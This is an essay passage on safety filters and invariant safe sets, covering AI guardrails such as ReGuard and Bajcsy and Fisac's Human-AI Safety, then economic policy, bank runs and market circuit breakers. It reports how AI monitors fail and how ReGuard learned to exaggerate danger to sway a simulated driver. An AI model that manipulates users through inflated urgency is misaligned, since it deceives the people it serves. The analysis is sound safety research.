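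Now suppose the others can add two only after a turn in which they added none, perhaps because a large order takes a turn to prepare. Otherwise they can add at most one. If the state is still just the count, it doesn't include what happened in the last turn, so a sound model has to allow two additions every turn, and the kernel is still empty.

The result changes when a second state variable records whether the last turn was quiet, meaning the others added nothing. Of the eight acceptable combinations, the agent now loses only from three open obligations after a quiet turn. From the other seven it stays safe by clearing one obligation every turn. When the others add two, the count rises by one, but they then need a quiet turn before they can add two again, and the agent brings the count back down during that turn. Whether three open obligations are safe therefore depends on the previous turn,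 much as the safety of a 90% load depended on how fast the load was rising, which the model had left out.

The agent has to clear an obligation when three are open, or when two are open after a quiet turn. In the other winning states it can spend the turn on something else. If it can't tell whether the last turn was quiet, it has to clear one whenever two or more are open.

### What each player observes

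In this algorithm, the agent moves first and the opponent sees that move before responding. The order can determine who wins. Suppose a thief tries to withdraw money from one of two accounts each turn, and the agent can lock only one account at a time. If the agent has to choose first, the thief can always use the other account, but an agent that sees the request first can lock the right one every time. A designer who doesn't know the order should assume that the opponent sees the agent's move. The algorithm also assumes that the agent knows the current state exactly.

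In continuous time, the counterpart of the algorithm is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest value that $h$ takes between time $t$ and a deadline $T$ when both players play perfectly. At the deadline $V = h$, and before it

$$\min\left\{h - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\right\} = 0.$$

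The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the present margin. The second keeps $V$ constant when both sides play optimally and the smallest margin is still to come. The agent can stay safe until the deadline if and only if $V \ge 0$.

For the online service, suppose again that the agent can change the load by up to 1 per minute and the other customers by up to $W$ per minute, with $W > 1$. The solution is $V = 1 - x - (W-1)(T-t)$. The condition $V \ge 0$ gives the same widening safe set as before, so the earlier conservative model was already a game against the worst possible customers. The order of moves doesn't matter here because the two rates add.

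### When the game is too large to solve

Solving the equation on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values for each of 13 variables, the grid would have $10^{26}$ points. Derajić trains neural networks on solutions calculated in advance, because a robot can't solve the equation again each time it sees a new room. Since $V$ never exceeds $h$, his networks predict only the difference $h - V$ and can't make it negative. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has detected, however inaccurate the network is, but it may still include states from which a crash is unavoidable. He also replaced the grid with a search over extreme control inputs, which produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

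*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) points out that the algorithm may never stop if there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent holds a whole number of credits and must not run out, but the opponent can take one credit every turn. The first pass removes the state with one credit, the second removes the state with two, and so on without end, even though the correct answer is that no state is safe.

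Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, group the states of a continuous system into boxes. They look for an action that is safe throughout a box, then for a safe action in every box that could come next, and so on. The boxes are a sound overapproximation, so failing to find such actions may mean only that the boxes are too coarse. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can calculate the exact losing set for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete jumps.

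### Games against the user

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies this theory to conversations. In one of its examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. That step is harmless in itself, but the child may take a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A safe reply would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start. The situation after the chatbot's reply resembles that of the car that is still on the road but can no longer stop in time.

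The state in their game is the AI system's internal representation $z$ of the interaction, because the system can't observe the user's beliefs or everything else in the world. From $z$ the system derives a set $B(z)$ of things the user might do next. With $z'$ for the next representation, the value of the game satisfies

$$V(z) = \max_{a}\ \min_{b \in B(z)}\ \min\{h(z),\ \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\}.$$

A safety filter built on this game has a fallback policy, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action, and a rule that replaces the action if the fallback couldn't. The main theorem states that if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe, the filtered system stays safe with any underlying AI model and any user whose actions stay within $B(z)$.

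"Safe" here means the system never enters a state it would itself classify as a possible failure. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that the user can still be harmed, since a chatbot may write something racist without detecting the harm, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also needs an accurate monitor. The equation takes the worst case over the user's actions but an average over what the system observes next, so its value may be positive even if an unlikely observation would make failure certain.

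The choice of which actions to include in $B(z)$ matters most. A designer can include every possible action or leave out reckless ones, such as people knowingly harming themselves. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model to generate varied human responses. That would help with testing, but a sample of responses can't show that $B(z)$ is complete. Bajcsy and Fisac expect statistical assurances rather than hard guarantees for the foreseeable future.

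### Guardrails that recover

A *guardrail* is a component that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs while it is in use. Most guardrails classify text and block whatever they flag. Blocking is a poor response when a car is heading for an obstacle, because doing nothing also causes a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail called ReGuard that proposes a safe action instead.

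Their safe set is the viability kernel in the language model's *latent space*, the space of its internal representations. They measure the margin $h$ in outcomes, such as metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in a budget, rather than in words. To find the set, they fine-tuned a small Llama model with one billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model learns a score $Q$ for each action, and the training target is

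$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s') + \gamma \min\{h(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next real state and the next latent state. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, because without discounting the standard training method may not converge. A negative score means that the action leads to failure, and the action with the highest score serves as the fallback. In the driving tests they changed the target so that the guardrail also learned to reach the end of the track.

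In the first driving test, ReGuard and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning each steered a simulated car past two obstacles using only a text description of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and GPT-5 in 39.5%, compared with 85.2% for a controller with direct access to the car's position and heading. ReGuard approved 99% of the actions from which it could recover, but it also approved 44% of those that left its fallback unable to prevent a failure. Wrongly approving such actions is the most serious error for a safety filter.

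Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three other language models that were driving. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to stop the run when it predicted a failure on the next step. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because a stopped run didn't count as a crash, and its success rate was no higher than that of the unsupervised models. Adding a good recovery policy to Llama Guard didn't help much, because the classifier predicted failures only one step ahead and its warnings often came too late for recovery.

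In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. Three small Llama models each succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few to tell these systems apart with confidence.

The last test comes closest to a game with another person. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver, played by a fixed Llama model. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it knew what to do.

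The simulated driver did not try to cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues choose the agent's policy to maximize safety without assuming the worst possible user policy, although they mention that the theory has a version that does. They offer no formal guarantee, and the training needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Their results are good evidence that looking several steps ahead and having a fallback work better than refusing when stopping is impossible, but not evidence about hostile or inventive users.

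### Invariants over a conversation

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) want forward invariance for whole conversations. Many conversations go wrong gradually, through replies that each seem acceptable. In their earlier experiments with small talk, language models drifted back toward giving information and assistance even when instructed to chat casually.

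Ramnauth and colleagues call a reply admissible if it leads to an acceptable state for every possible reaction in a given set. This test checks only one turn ahead, so it doesn't guarantee invariance. In the obligations game where the others can add two, clearing an obligation from state 2 is admissible because the count can then reach at most 3, but from state 3 no action is admissible. The test keeps the system safe forever only if the designer has already reduced the acceptable states to the kernel. Ramnauth and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest extending the test by simulating a few turns ahead.

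The Grounded Observer system has one model propose a reply and a separate component check it before the user receives it. For example, a rule may require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated. If the rule tolerates a shortfall of 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes, but one that scores 0.21 fails, and the model has to write another or use a prepared fallback.

They used this design for small talk, for robots that helped autistic adults practice conversation at home, and for a robot in a school room where upset children calm down. The right fallback differed in each place. At home, the robot skipped a session if it detected several people talking to each other. At school, it sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one topic, although interrupting is normally rude. A child's mood could also change quickly, and questions that suited a calm child could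 upset a distressed one further.

Ramnauth and colleagues claim no absolute guarantee, because the observer relies on estimated scores and an incomplete picture of the interaction. These deployments show that an outside check can steer conversations, but also that the state and moves needed for a proof are hard to write down.

### Moves missing from the list

A safety proof that assumes worst-case play holds whatever strategy the opponent chooses, but only if it accounts for every move the opponent can make. In aircraft collision avoidance, as Bajcsy and Fisac note, engineers derive the possible moves from limits on thrust and on the angle of the wings to the airflow, which even a more cunning pilot can't exceed. A program that rejects every request outside a short list gives similar protection. An open conversation has neither physical limits on what the other party can say nor a short list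 of allowed requests.

Other parties can also gain new moves after the proof is finished. Suppose they could add only one obligation per turn when the designer calculated the kernel, and the firm then starts accepting double orders. The old certificate lists states 0 to 3 as safe, but now no state is. Recalculating the kernel would show this but would not make the agent safer.

A single surprise is easier to survive. If the others add two obligations just once, an agent with two open ends up with three and can continue, but an agent with three open fails at once. An agent that starts with one open and clears one every turn can survive two such surprises. But the safety filter doesn't require the agent to clear an obligation until three are open. If the agent does other work until then, the count can rise to three, leaving no room for a move the designer missed.

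### Coalitions

Suppose two clients can each add one obligation per turn. Against either client alone, states 0 to 3 are safe. Together they can add two, and the kernel is empty. Certifying safety against each client separately therefore doesn't certify it against both together. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) makes the relevant distinction between states from which one player can force an outcome whatever the others do and states from which the players can reach it by cooperating.

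The usual remedy is to treat everyone else as a single opponent who controls all their moves. This covers deliberate collusion and the more ordinary case where two clients happen to order at the same time. The designer then needs a limit on their combined moves that still holds when new clients arrive. If ten clients can each add one obligation per turn, the agent has to be able to clear ten per turn.

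Some moves are possible only for a coalition. If a payment needs approval from two employees, neither can release it, so a list of what each employee can do alone would omit the release. A designer has to look for such joint moves separately, and their number grows quickly with the number of people and programs.

### The price of treating cooperative people as enemies

Most clients aren't trying to cause a breach. Suppose they add no obligations in 60% of turns, one in 30% and two in 10%, independently each time. An agent that starts with nothing open and clears one obligation every turn then lasts 510 turns on average before it reaches four. That average doesn't apply to a client who wants to cause a breach. Against a perfect opponent, the agent can guarantee only the first two turns, because the breach can come in the third. A designer who insists on a permanent guarantee has to reject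 the arrangement, although it usually works for a long time with ordinary clients.

Bajcsy and Fisac report that pessimistic models of people have often made automated systems overly cautious even in ordinary situations. Researchers have responded by using data to predict a smaller set of likely actions, but the guarantee then covers only people who act as predicted. Bajcsy and Fisac also give a good reason to keep the set large. It then includes people whose behavior is rare in the training data, who get the least protection from a filter that plans only for typical users.

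Treating people as opponents can also encourage an agent to manipulate them. In the driving test, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capital letters when the driver responded only to urgency. That is reasonable just before a collision, but it would be much harder to justify in a shopping or investment agent that learned to exaggerate danger whenever doing so improved its safety score. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse these methods to manipulate users.

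The game can sometimes include cooperation as an assumption. Suppose the clients can still add two obligations per turn, but agree to add none in any turn that begins with three open. States 0 to 3 are then all safe, because the count falls from three to two and can't rise above three from the lower states. But one client who breaks the agreement when three are open can still cause a breach. If the firm refuses new orders whenever three are open, the guarantee no longer depends on the clients' goodwill. It holds even if they rush to order before the cutoff, as long as they can't add more than two in a turn.

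## When people react to the safety rule itself

In the last example, the firm stayed safe by refusing new orders whenever three were open, even if clients rushed to order before the cutoff. The cutoff itself would cause that rush, so a designer who studied the clients before the firm announced it would have underestimated how quickly they can order. People may change what they do when they hear about a limit, whereas a bridge's steel doesn't weaken when an engineer posts a weight limit. A certificate based on people's earlier behavior may therefore be wrong once they know the rule.

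### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models of whole economies predicted the next few quarters well, and they also used the models to compare government policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a good forecasting record does not justify using a model to compare policies.

The models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, x_t, b, e_t),$$

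where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy variables such as tax rates, $e$ random shocks and $b$ a list of constants that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put the planned values of $x$ into the equation and kept $b$ the same. But $b$ summarizes people's decisions, and people decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ describes the government's policy rule, the constants are really a function $b(\lambda)$, so a new rule changes both $x$ and $b$.

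One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimate of its effect treated every credit as permanent, although a firm that expects a credit to disappear has an extra reason to buy now. Let $q$ be the chance that a credit starts next year if there is none now, $p$ the chance that an existing credit continues, $r$ the cost of capital and $\delta$ the yearly depreciation. Lucas's formulas imply that the true effect of switching the credit on exceeds the standard estimate by the factor

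$$\frac{1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}.$$

With $r = 0.14$, $\delta = 0.15$ and a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, the factor is about 4.5. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller figure in practice, because he had assumed firms adjust fully within a year.

Lucas's model of inflation and output is another example. A seller whose price rises unexpectedly can't tell whether all prices are rising or only his own, so he produces more. As long as the government's policy stays the same, the data show a stable relationship in which higher inflation goes with higher output. If the government tries to use this relationship by raising inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher inflation and output returns to its old path.

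Records of the load customers put on an online service have the same weakness. They can be long, accurate and useful for forecasting next week's load under the old rule, but they don't show how customers will behave under a new one. Lucas thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people respond to a rule they have discussed and understood in advance, but not how they respond to a series of unannounced decisions. His examples show that the error from relying on past behavior can be large, but not that it always is.

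### Retraining until the model fits

A designer could introduce the rule, observe how people react and update the model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this process converges. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

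Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once people are subject to it. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $G(\theta)$, the model that best fits $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. A model is *performatively stable* if $G(\theta) = \theta$, so that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The convergence theorem uses three constants:

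- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far data points have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss, the function that measures prediction error, changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
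- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.

If the parameters change by some amount $\Delta$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ and the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. Because the loss curves by at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the remaining distance to a single stable model if

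$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Perdomo and colleagues also give examples where this inequality or either condition on the loss fails and retraining never settles. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* still gives the same condition.

Convergence isn't enough for a safety guarantee. Suppose the agent that manages load on the online service holds in reserve the ability to remove load at a certain rate. Each month, the designer sets this reserve to the fastest rate at which the other customers added load the previous month. The customers take a large reserve as a sign that capacity will soon be scarce, so they add load at 0.2 per minute plus half the reserve. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma = \beta$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the condition for convergence is satisfied. The reserve starts at 0, rises to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. But customers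 add load at 0.3 per minute when the reserve is 0.2, and at 0.35 when it is 0.3, so every certificate the designer issues along the way is wrong.

An invariance guarantee needs a reserve at least as large as the reaction it causes. Here any reserve of 0.4 or more works from the first day, but if customers raised their rate by the full amount of the reserve, no reserve would work. A reserve can work without being a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Suppose customers similarly rush at 1 per minute if the reserve is below 0.5 and add nothing if it is 0.5 or more, because they trust that the service will stay available. A fixed reserve of 0.5 then keeps the service safe permanently. If a designer sees the quiet customers, decides the reserve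 is unnecessary and removes it, the rush returns. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that jumps like this are common where decision-makers act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any available model, and for some values of $\varepsilon$ retraining leads to it. The framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which excludes customers who remember last month's cancellations. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated borrowers' reactions, so the experiment doesn't show how large $\varepsilon$ is among real borrowers.

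### The self-consistency requirement

Let $\pi$ be the rule, meaning the safety filter together with whatever people know or believe about it. Let $F_\pi(x,u)$ be the set of rates of change that are possible in state $x$ under input $u$ once the rule is in force. The safe set is invariant if

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } v \in F_\pi(x,\pi(x)).$$

When people react to the safety rule, the barrier condition must still hold for a sound model of the system, but that model now depends on the rule. A designer therefore can't measure the dynamics first and choose the rule afterwards. A bound on what adversaries can do avoids this problem only if it still holds once the rule is in place.

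Suppose the other customers have never added load faster than 0.5 per minute, and the agent can remove load, including their jobs, at up to 1 per minute. If it removes load at full speed whenever the service is full, the load then falls by at least 0.5 per minute, so the set $x \le 1$ is invariant.

The operator then announces that at full load the agent will cancel jobs, starting with the newest. Customers now want to submit their jobs before others do. They add no load while the service is below 80%, and above that the rate at which they add it rises steadily, reaching $m$ at 100%. The agent can hold a full service at 100% only if $m \le 1$, just as it needed $W \le 1$ when the other customers could add load at any time. The old certificate therefore fails if $m > 1$.

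For $m = 1.25$, a smaller set is still invariant. If the agent removes load at full speed, the load changes at

$$\dot x = 1.25\,\frac{x - 0.8}{0.2} - 1 = 6.25\,(x - 0.96),$$

so it falls below 96% and rises above it. From 97%, it passes 100% after about 13 seconds. The designer could therefore keep the load at or below 96%. But customers will eventually notice that the agent starts cancelling jobs at 96%, and if they then rush toward that point instead, the same calculation gives a limit of 92%, then 88%, and so on. A hidden limit works only while people react to the published one. To stop the regress, the operator has to bring $m$ down to 1 or less, for example with a quota or by taking away the reason to hurry.

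### A promise that prevents the run

Bank runs show that a reaction to a rule can also make a system safer. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard theory, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. One hundred people each deposit \$1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in assets that are worth \$1 per dollar invested if it sells them early and \$2 if it waits. It promises \$1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

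If only these 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 grow to \$136, which gives the 75 who wait \$1.813 each. That is more than they would get by withdrawing, so nobody else withdraws. But if 79 people withdraw, the bank owes \$101.12 and has only \$100. A depositor who can wait does better by withdrawing if he expects more than 56.25% of the others to withdraw. Expectations are therefore self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a normal day, 25 people withdraw, and if everyone expects a run, all 100 try to. A certificate for this bank has to cover both outcomes, since its rules allow both.

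If the bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, anyone who waits gets \$1.813, whatever the others do. Diamond and Dybvig call waiting a dominant strategy, the best choice for these depositors even if they expect everyone else to behave irrationally. No run starts, so the bank never has to refuse anyone. Someone predicting from records made before the announcement, which include runs, would have expected the bank to turn people away often.

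The bank enforces the limit of 25 payments, so it holds whatever people believe, but their beliefs determine who gets paid. If all 100 depositors came in random order, only about six of the 25 who need money would receive it. Diamond notes that the hard part is convincing depositors that the bank will stop paying at the right time. Ennis and Keister later found that a policy maker who hasn't committed to the limit may exceed it during a run, because some of the people still in line really need their money.

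### When the number of genuine withdrawals is uncertain

If the number of people who need money early varies, the bank doesn't know where to set the limit on withdrawals. With Diamond's figures, any limit from 25 to 56 people prevents a run, because even if 56 withdraw, those who wait still get about \$1.29, slightly more than the \$1.28 paid to those who withdraw early. If no more than 56 people ever need money early, the bank can set the limit at 56 without refusing any of them.

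If as many as 70 people may need their money early, a limit of 56 can leave 14 of them without it. If the bank raises the limit to 70, those who wait may get only \$0.69, so people again have a reason to join a run. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number who need money early is random, no contract that pays people in order of arrival can share the risk as well as possible, because the bank pays those at the front of the line before it knows how many are behind them. Before the United States had deposit insurance, its banks regularly suspended payments, so the threat of suspension was often not enough to prevent runs.

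A limit on withdrawals can cause a run when investors are uncertain. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) models a fund in which some investors learn on day one that it may lose money. They don't learn until day two whether it has, or whether they will need their own money that day. If the fund always pays on request, they wait, because they can still withdraw in full on day two. The possibility of a limit on day two can lead them to withdraw on day one instead.

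Investors may decide differently if the fund can stop withdrawals, which is called a *gate*. Suppose the fund has cash for the 30 people who will need it on day two. If the news is bad, ten informed investors who could have waited also want to leave. Forty people then compete for 30 payments, and a quarter of them find the gate closed. Someone who badly needs the money on day two is therefore safer leaving on day one. Cipriani and colleagues prove that in some situations investors run early only because the gate is possible. They also show that closing the gate can be the fund's best choice once trouble comes, so investors may not believe a promise never to use it.

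Money market funds invest cash in short-term debt and let investors withdraw it on demand. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that from October 2016 US rules allowed many of these funds to suspend withdrawals (a "gate") or charge a fee on them if assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. The paper found that this possibility made the run of March 2020 worse. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the US securities regulator, the SEC, thought that the possible fees and gates probably encouraged investors to withdraw and managers to sell less liquid assets at poor prices to stay above the threshold. In July 2023 the SEC removed both the gates and the fees tied to the threshold (SEC, 2023).

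### What the modeler has to know about expectations

To certify a rule, a designer needs an upper bound on how strongly people will push toward the limit while the rule is in force. The bound depends on where people think the limit is, whether they expect anyone to enforce it, how much they gain by acting before others, and what they don't yet know about their own needs. In the bank with 25 genuine withdrawals, depositors who trust the promise do best by waiting, whatever they expect the others to do, so the designer only has to know the payoffs. The money funds had a similar limit, but their investors were unsure what they would need later, and leaving early could be best for them.

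The operator of the online service can aim for the same property as the bank. If it assigns each hour's capacity by lottery among everyone who has asked, with one entry per customer, submitting a job a minute earlier gains nothing and customers have no reason to rush. The designer still has to check that customers can't get extra entries by opening more accounts.

Where no such design exists, a model that omits expectations is missing a state variable. The system can be in different states on two days with the same load if customers expect cancellations on only one of them. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can start a bank run even if many depositors know it is false, because they expect others to act on it. A filter that measures only the load can't detect these expectations until the rush has begun.

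Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." For an agent's designer, this means publishing the rule and keeping it the same long enough for people to understand it. If a developer updates a filter every week, last week's data describe reactions to a rule that is no longer in force. The most useful evidence comes from places that already have a similar rule, such as stock exchanges that halt trading when prices fall too far.

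## Market circuit breakers as a test

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded a year later with the first *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading for a time when prices fall too far. A stock market is an open system because people and programs trade in it for reasons nobody can list, and they all know the rules. A circuit breaker works much like a safety filter, overriding traders' choices once prices reach a limit, though no exchange claims to have proved an invariance theorem about its breaker. Regulators and exchanges have published detailed records of how the breakers performed.

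### The US rules

Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its level at the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These details come from the exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

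The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. The 1988 rule stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. As the index rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage, and in 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. On October 27 of that year, a fall of 350 points, or only 4.54%, stopped trading for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second threshold closed the market for the day. According to the Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and that setting them so close together may have added to the selling. The exchanges moved to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt, and in 2012 the exchanges adopted the present thresholds.

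A second rule, which the SEC also approved in 2012, prohibits trades in an individual stock outside a *price band* around a reference price. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* defines the reference price as the average trade price over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large stocks and some funds and 10% for most others, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reported at the time. For large stocks, it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day, according to the SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes (Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*).

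### What a halt keeps invariant

Suppose the safe set is "the S&P 500 is down at most 7% from the previous close". The market-wide breaker doesn't keep this set invariant, because it acts only once the index has fallen 7%, and trading may resume at a lower price 15 minutes later. On March 16, 2020, the index triggered the breaker and then fell as low as 12.18% below the previous close. After the first halt, no market-wide rule applies until the fall reaches 13%.

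During the halt, the recorded price can't change because there are no trades. This is a kind of forward invariance, but investors' opinions of what the companies are worth keep changing, and the first trades after the halt reflect all of those changes at once. The 20% threshold is the closest thing to a real floor, because trading stops for the rest of the day. But prices can jump past 20% between two readings of the index, and the next day's thresholds are based on the new, lower close. Three 20% falls in a row would take the index down about 49%.

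The price bands on single stocks do guarantee something exact, since no exchange may execute a trade outside them. But the band moves with the price. Suppose a stock's price falls at a steady proportional rate $r$ per minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The price then stays inside a 5% band as long as

$$\frac{5r}{e^{5r}-1} \ge 0.95,$$

which gives $r \le 0.0203$. The stock can therefore lose about 2% a minute without reaching the limit, and about 70% in an hour. The bands slow a fall, but they don't put a floor under the price.

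Both rules also cover only some trading venues. Futures on the S&P 500 trade on a separate exchange, CME in Chicago. In March 2020 its staff halted these futures by hand after hearing about each stock halt on a conference call. According to the Working Group, this took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began, so their records complied with the rule only because of this correction.

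Neither rule makes anyone buy. A market in which nobody can trade is safe by Lamport's definition, but an investor who needs cash during a halt can't get it by selling stock.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, investors were already nervous about Greece's finances. According to Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, the Dow was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 5.49% in the next five minutes.

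Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reported in *Crash Cart* that one institution was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500, worth more than \$4 billion. The seller's algorithm sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

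A busy market can usually absorb more sales, which is a reason to tie sales to volume, but volume also counts contracts that traders quickly pass on to each other. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands $n$ times within a minute. A minute with volume $V$ then leads to a volume of $0.09nV$ in the next, even with no other trading. If $n$ is more than about 11, the algorithm keeps speeding up in response to its own sales. If $n$ is smaller, its own sales still speed it up, but only to a limit.

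By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none (Institute for Financial Markets (2011)). The contract was at its low for the day, but buyers then returned and the price recovered, even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

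This is probably the best evidence that a halt can help, because the price rose while the original seller was still selling. But it is a single case, and nobody can observe what the market would have done without the five-second halt. The safeguard acts only when prices are about to move to an extreme, and some recovery from an extreme is likely anyway.

*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the final report by the CFTC and SEC, treats the trouble in individual stocks as a second liquidity crisis. FOW dates its start to 2:45, just as the futures were about to recover. According to the Working Group, about 86% of securities had lows less than 10% below their 2:40 price, but the other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent. The market-wide breaker never triggered because the Dow stayed above its 10% threshold. The market therefore stayed within the safe set, which was defined by an average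 of 30 stocks, all afternoon, while some other stocks lost nearly all their value. Regulators responded by adding limits on single stocks.

### 24 August 2015

Those limits had their first major test five years later, on Monday, August 24, 2015. Before the market opened that day, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had dropped more than 5% from Friday's close. The E-mini had fallen 5%, the most its exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

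The worst trouble was in *exchange-traded products*, mostly funds whose shares people buy and sell like stocks. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do that, they need to know what the holdings are worth. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against a sell-off delayed the start of trading in many stocks. Some fund prices then fell rapidly, and the price bands halted trading 1,278 times (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, so in many cases a five-minute pause evidently didn't settle the price.

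Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some of these products seemed to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings (Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*). Each of those trades could still have been within its band, because the reference price came from the fund's own recent trades. Basing the band on the value of the holdings would have required the prices that were missing.

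On this account, a safeguard for stocks helped cause a failure in funds, much as the two online services overloaded each other although each had a valid certificate. But the account is incomplete, because a large fund that holds Nasdaq stocks was also extremely volatile, even though all of those stocks opened on schedule. SEC staff named several other causes, including orders to sell at whatever price was available (Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*). Four in five exchange-traded products had no halt. The number of halts doesn't show whether they helped or did harm, since the wild prices that cause a halt would have occurred without one.

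### China, January 2016

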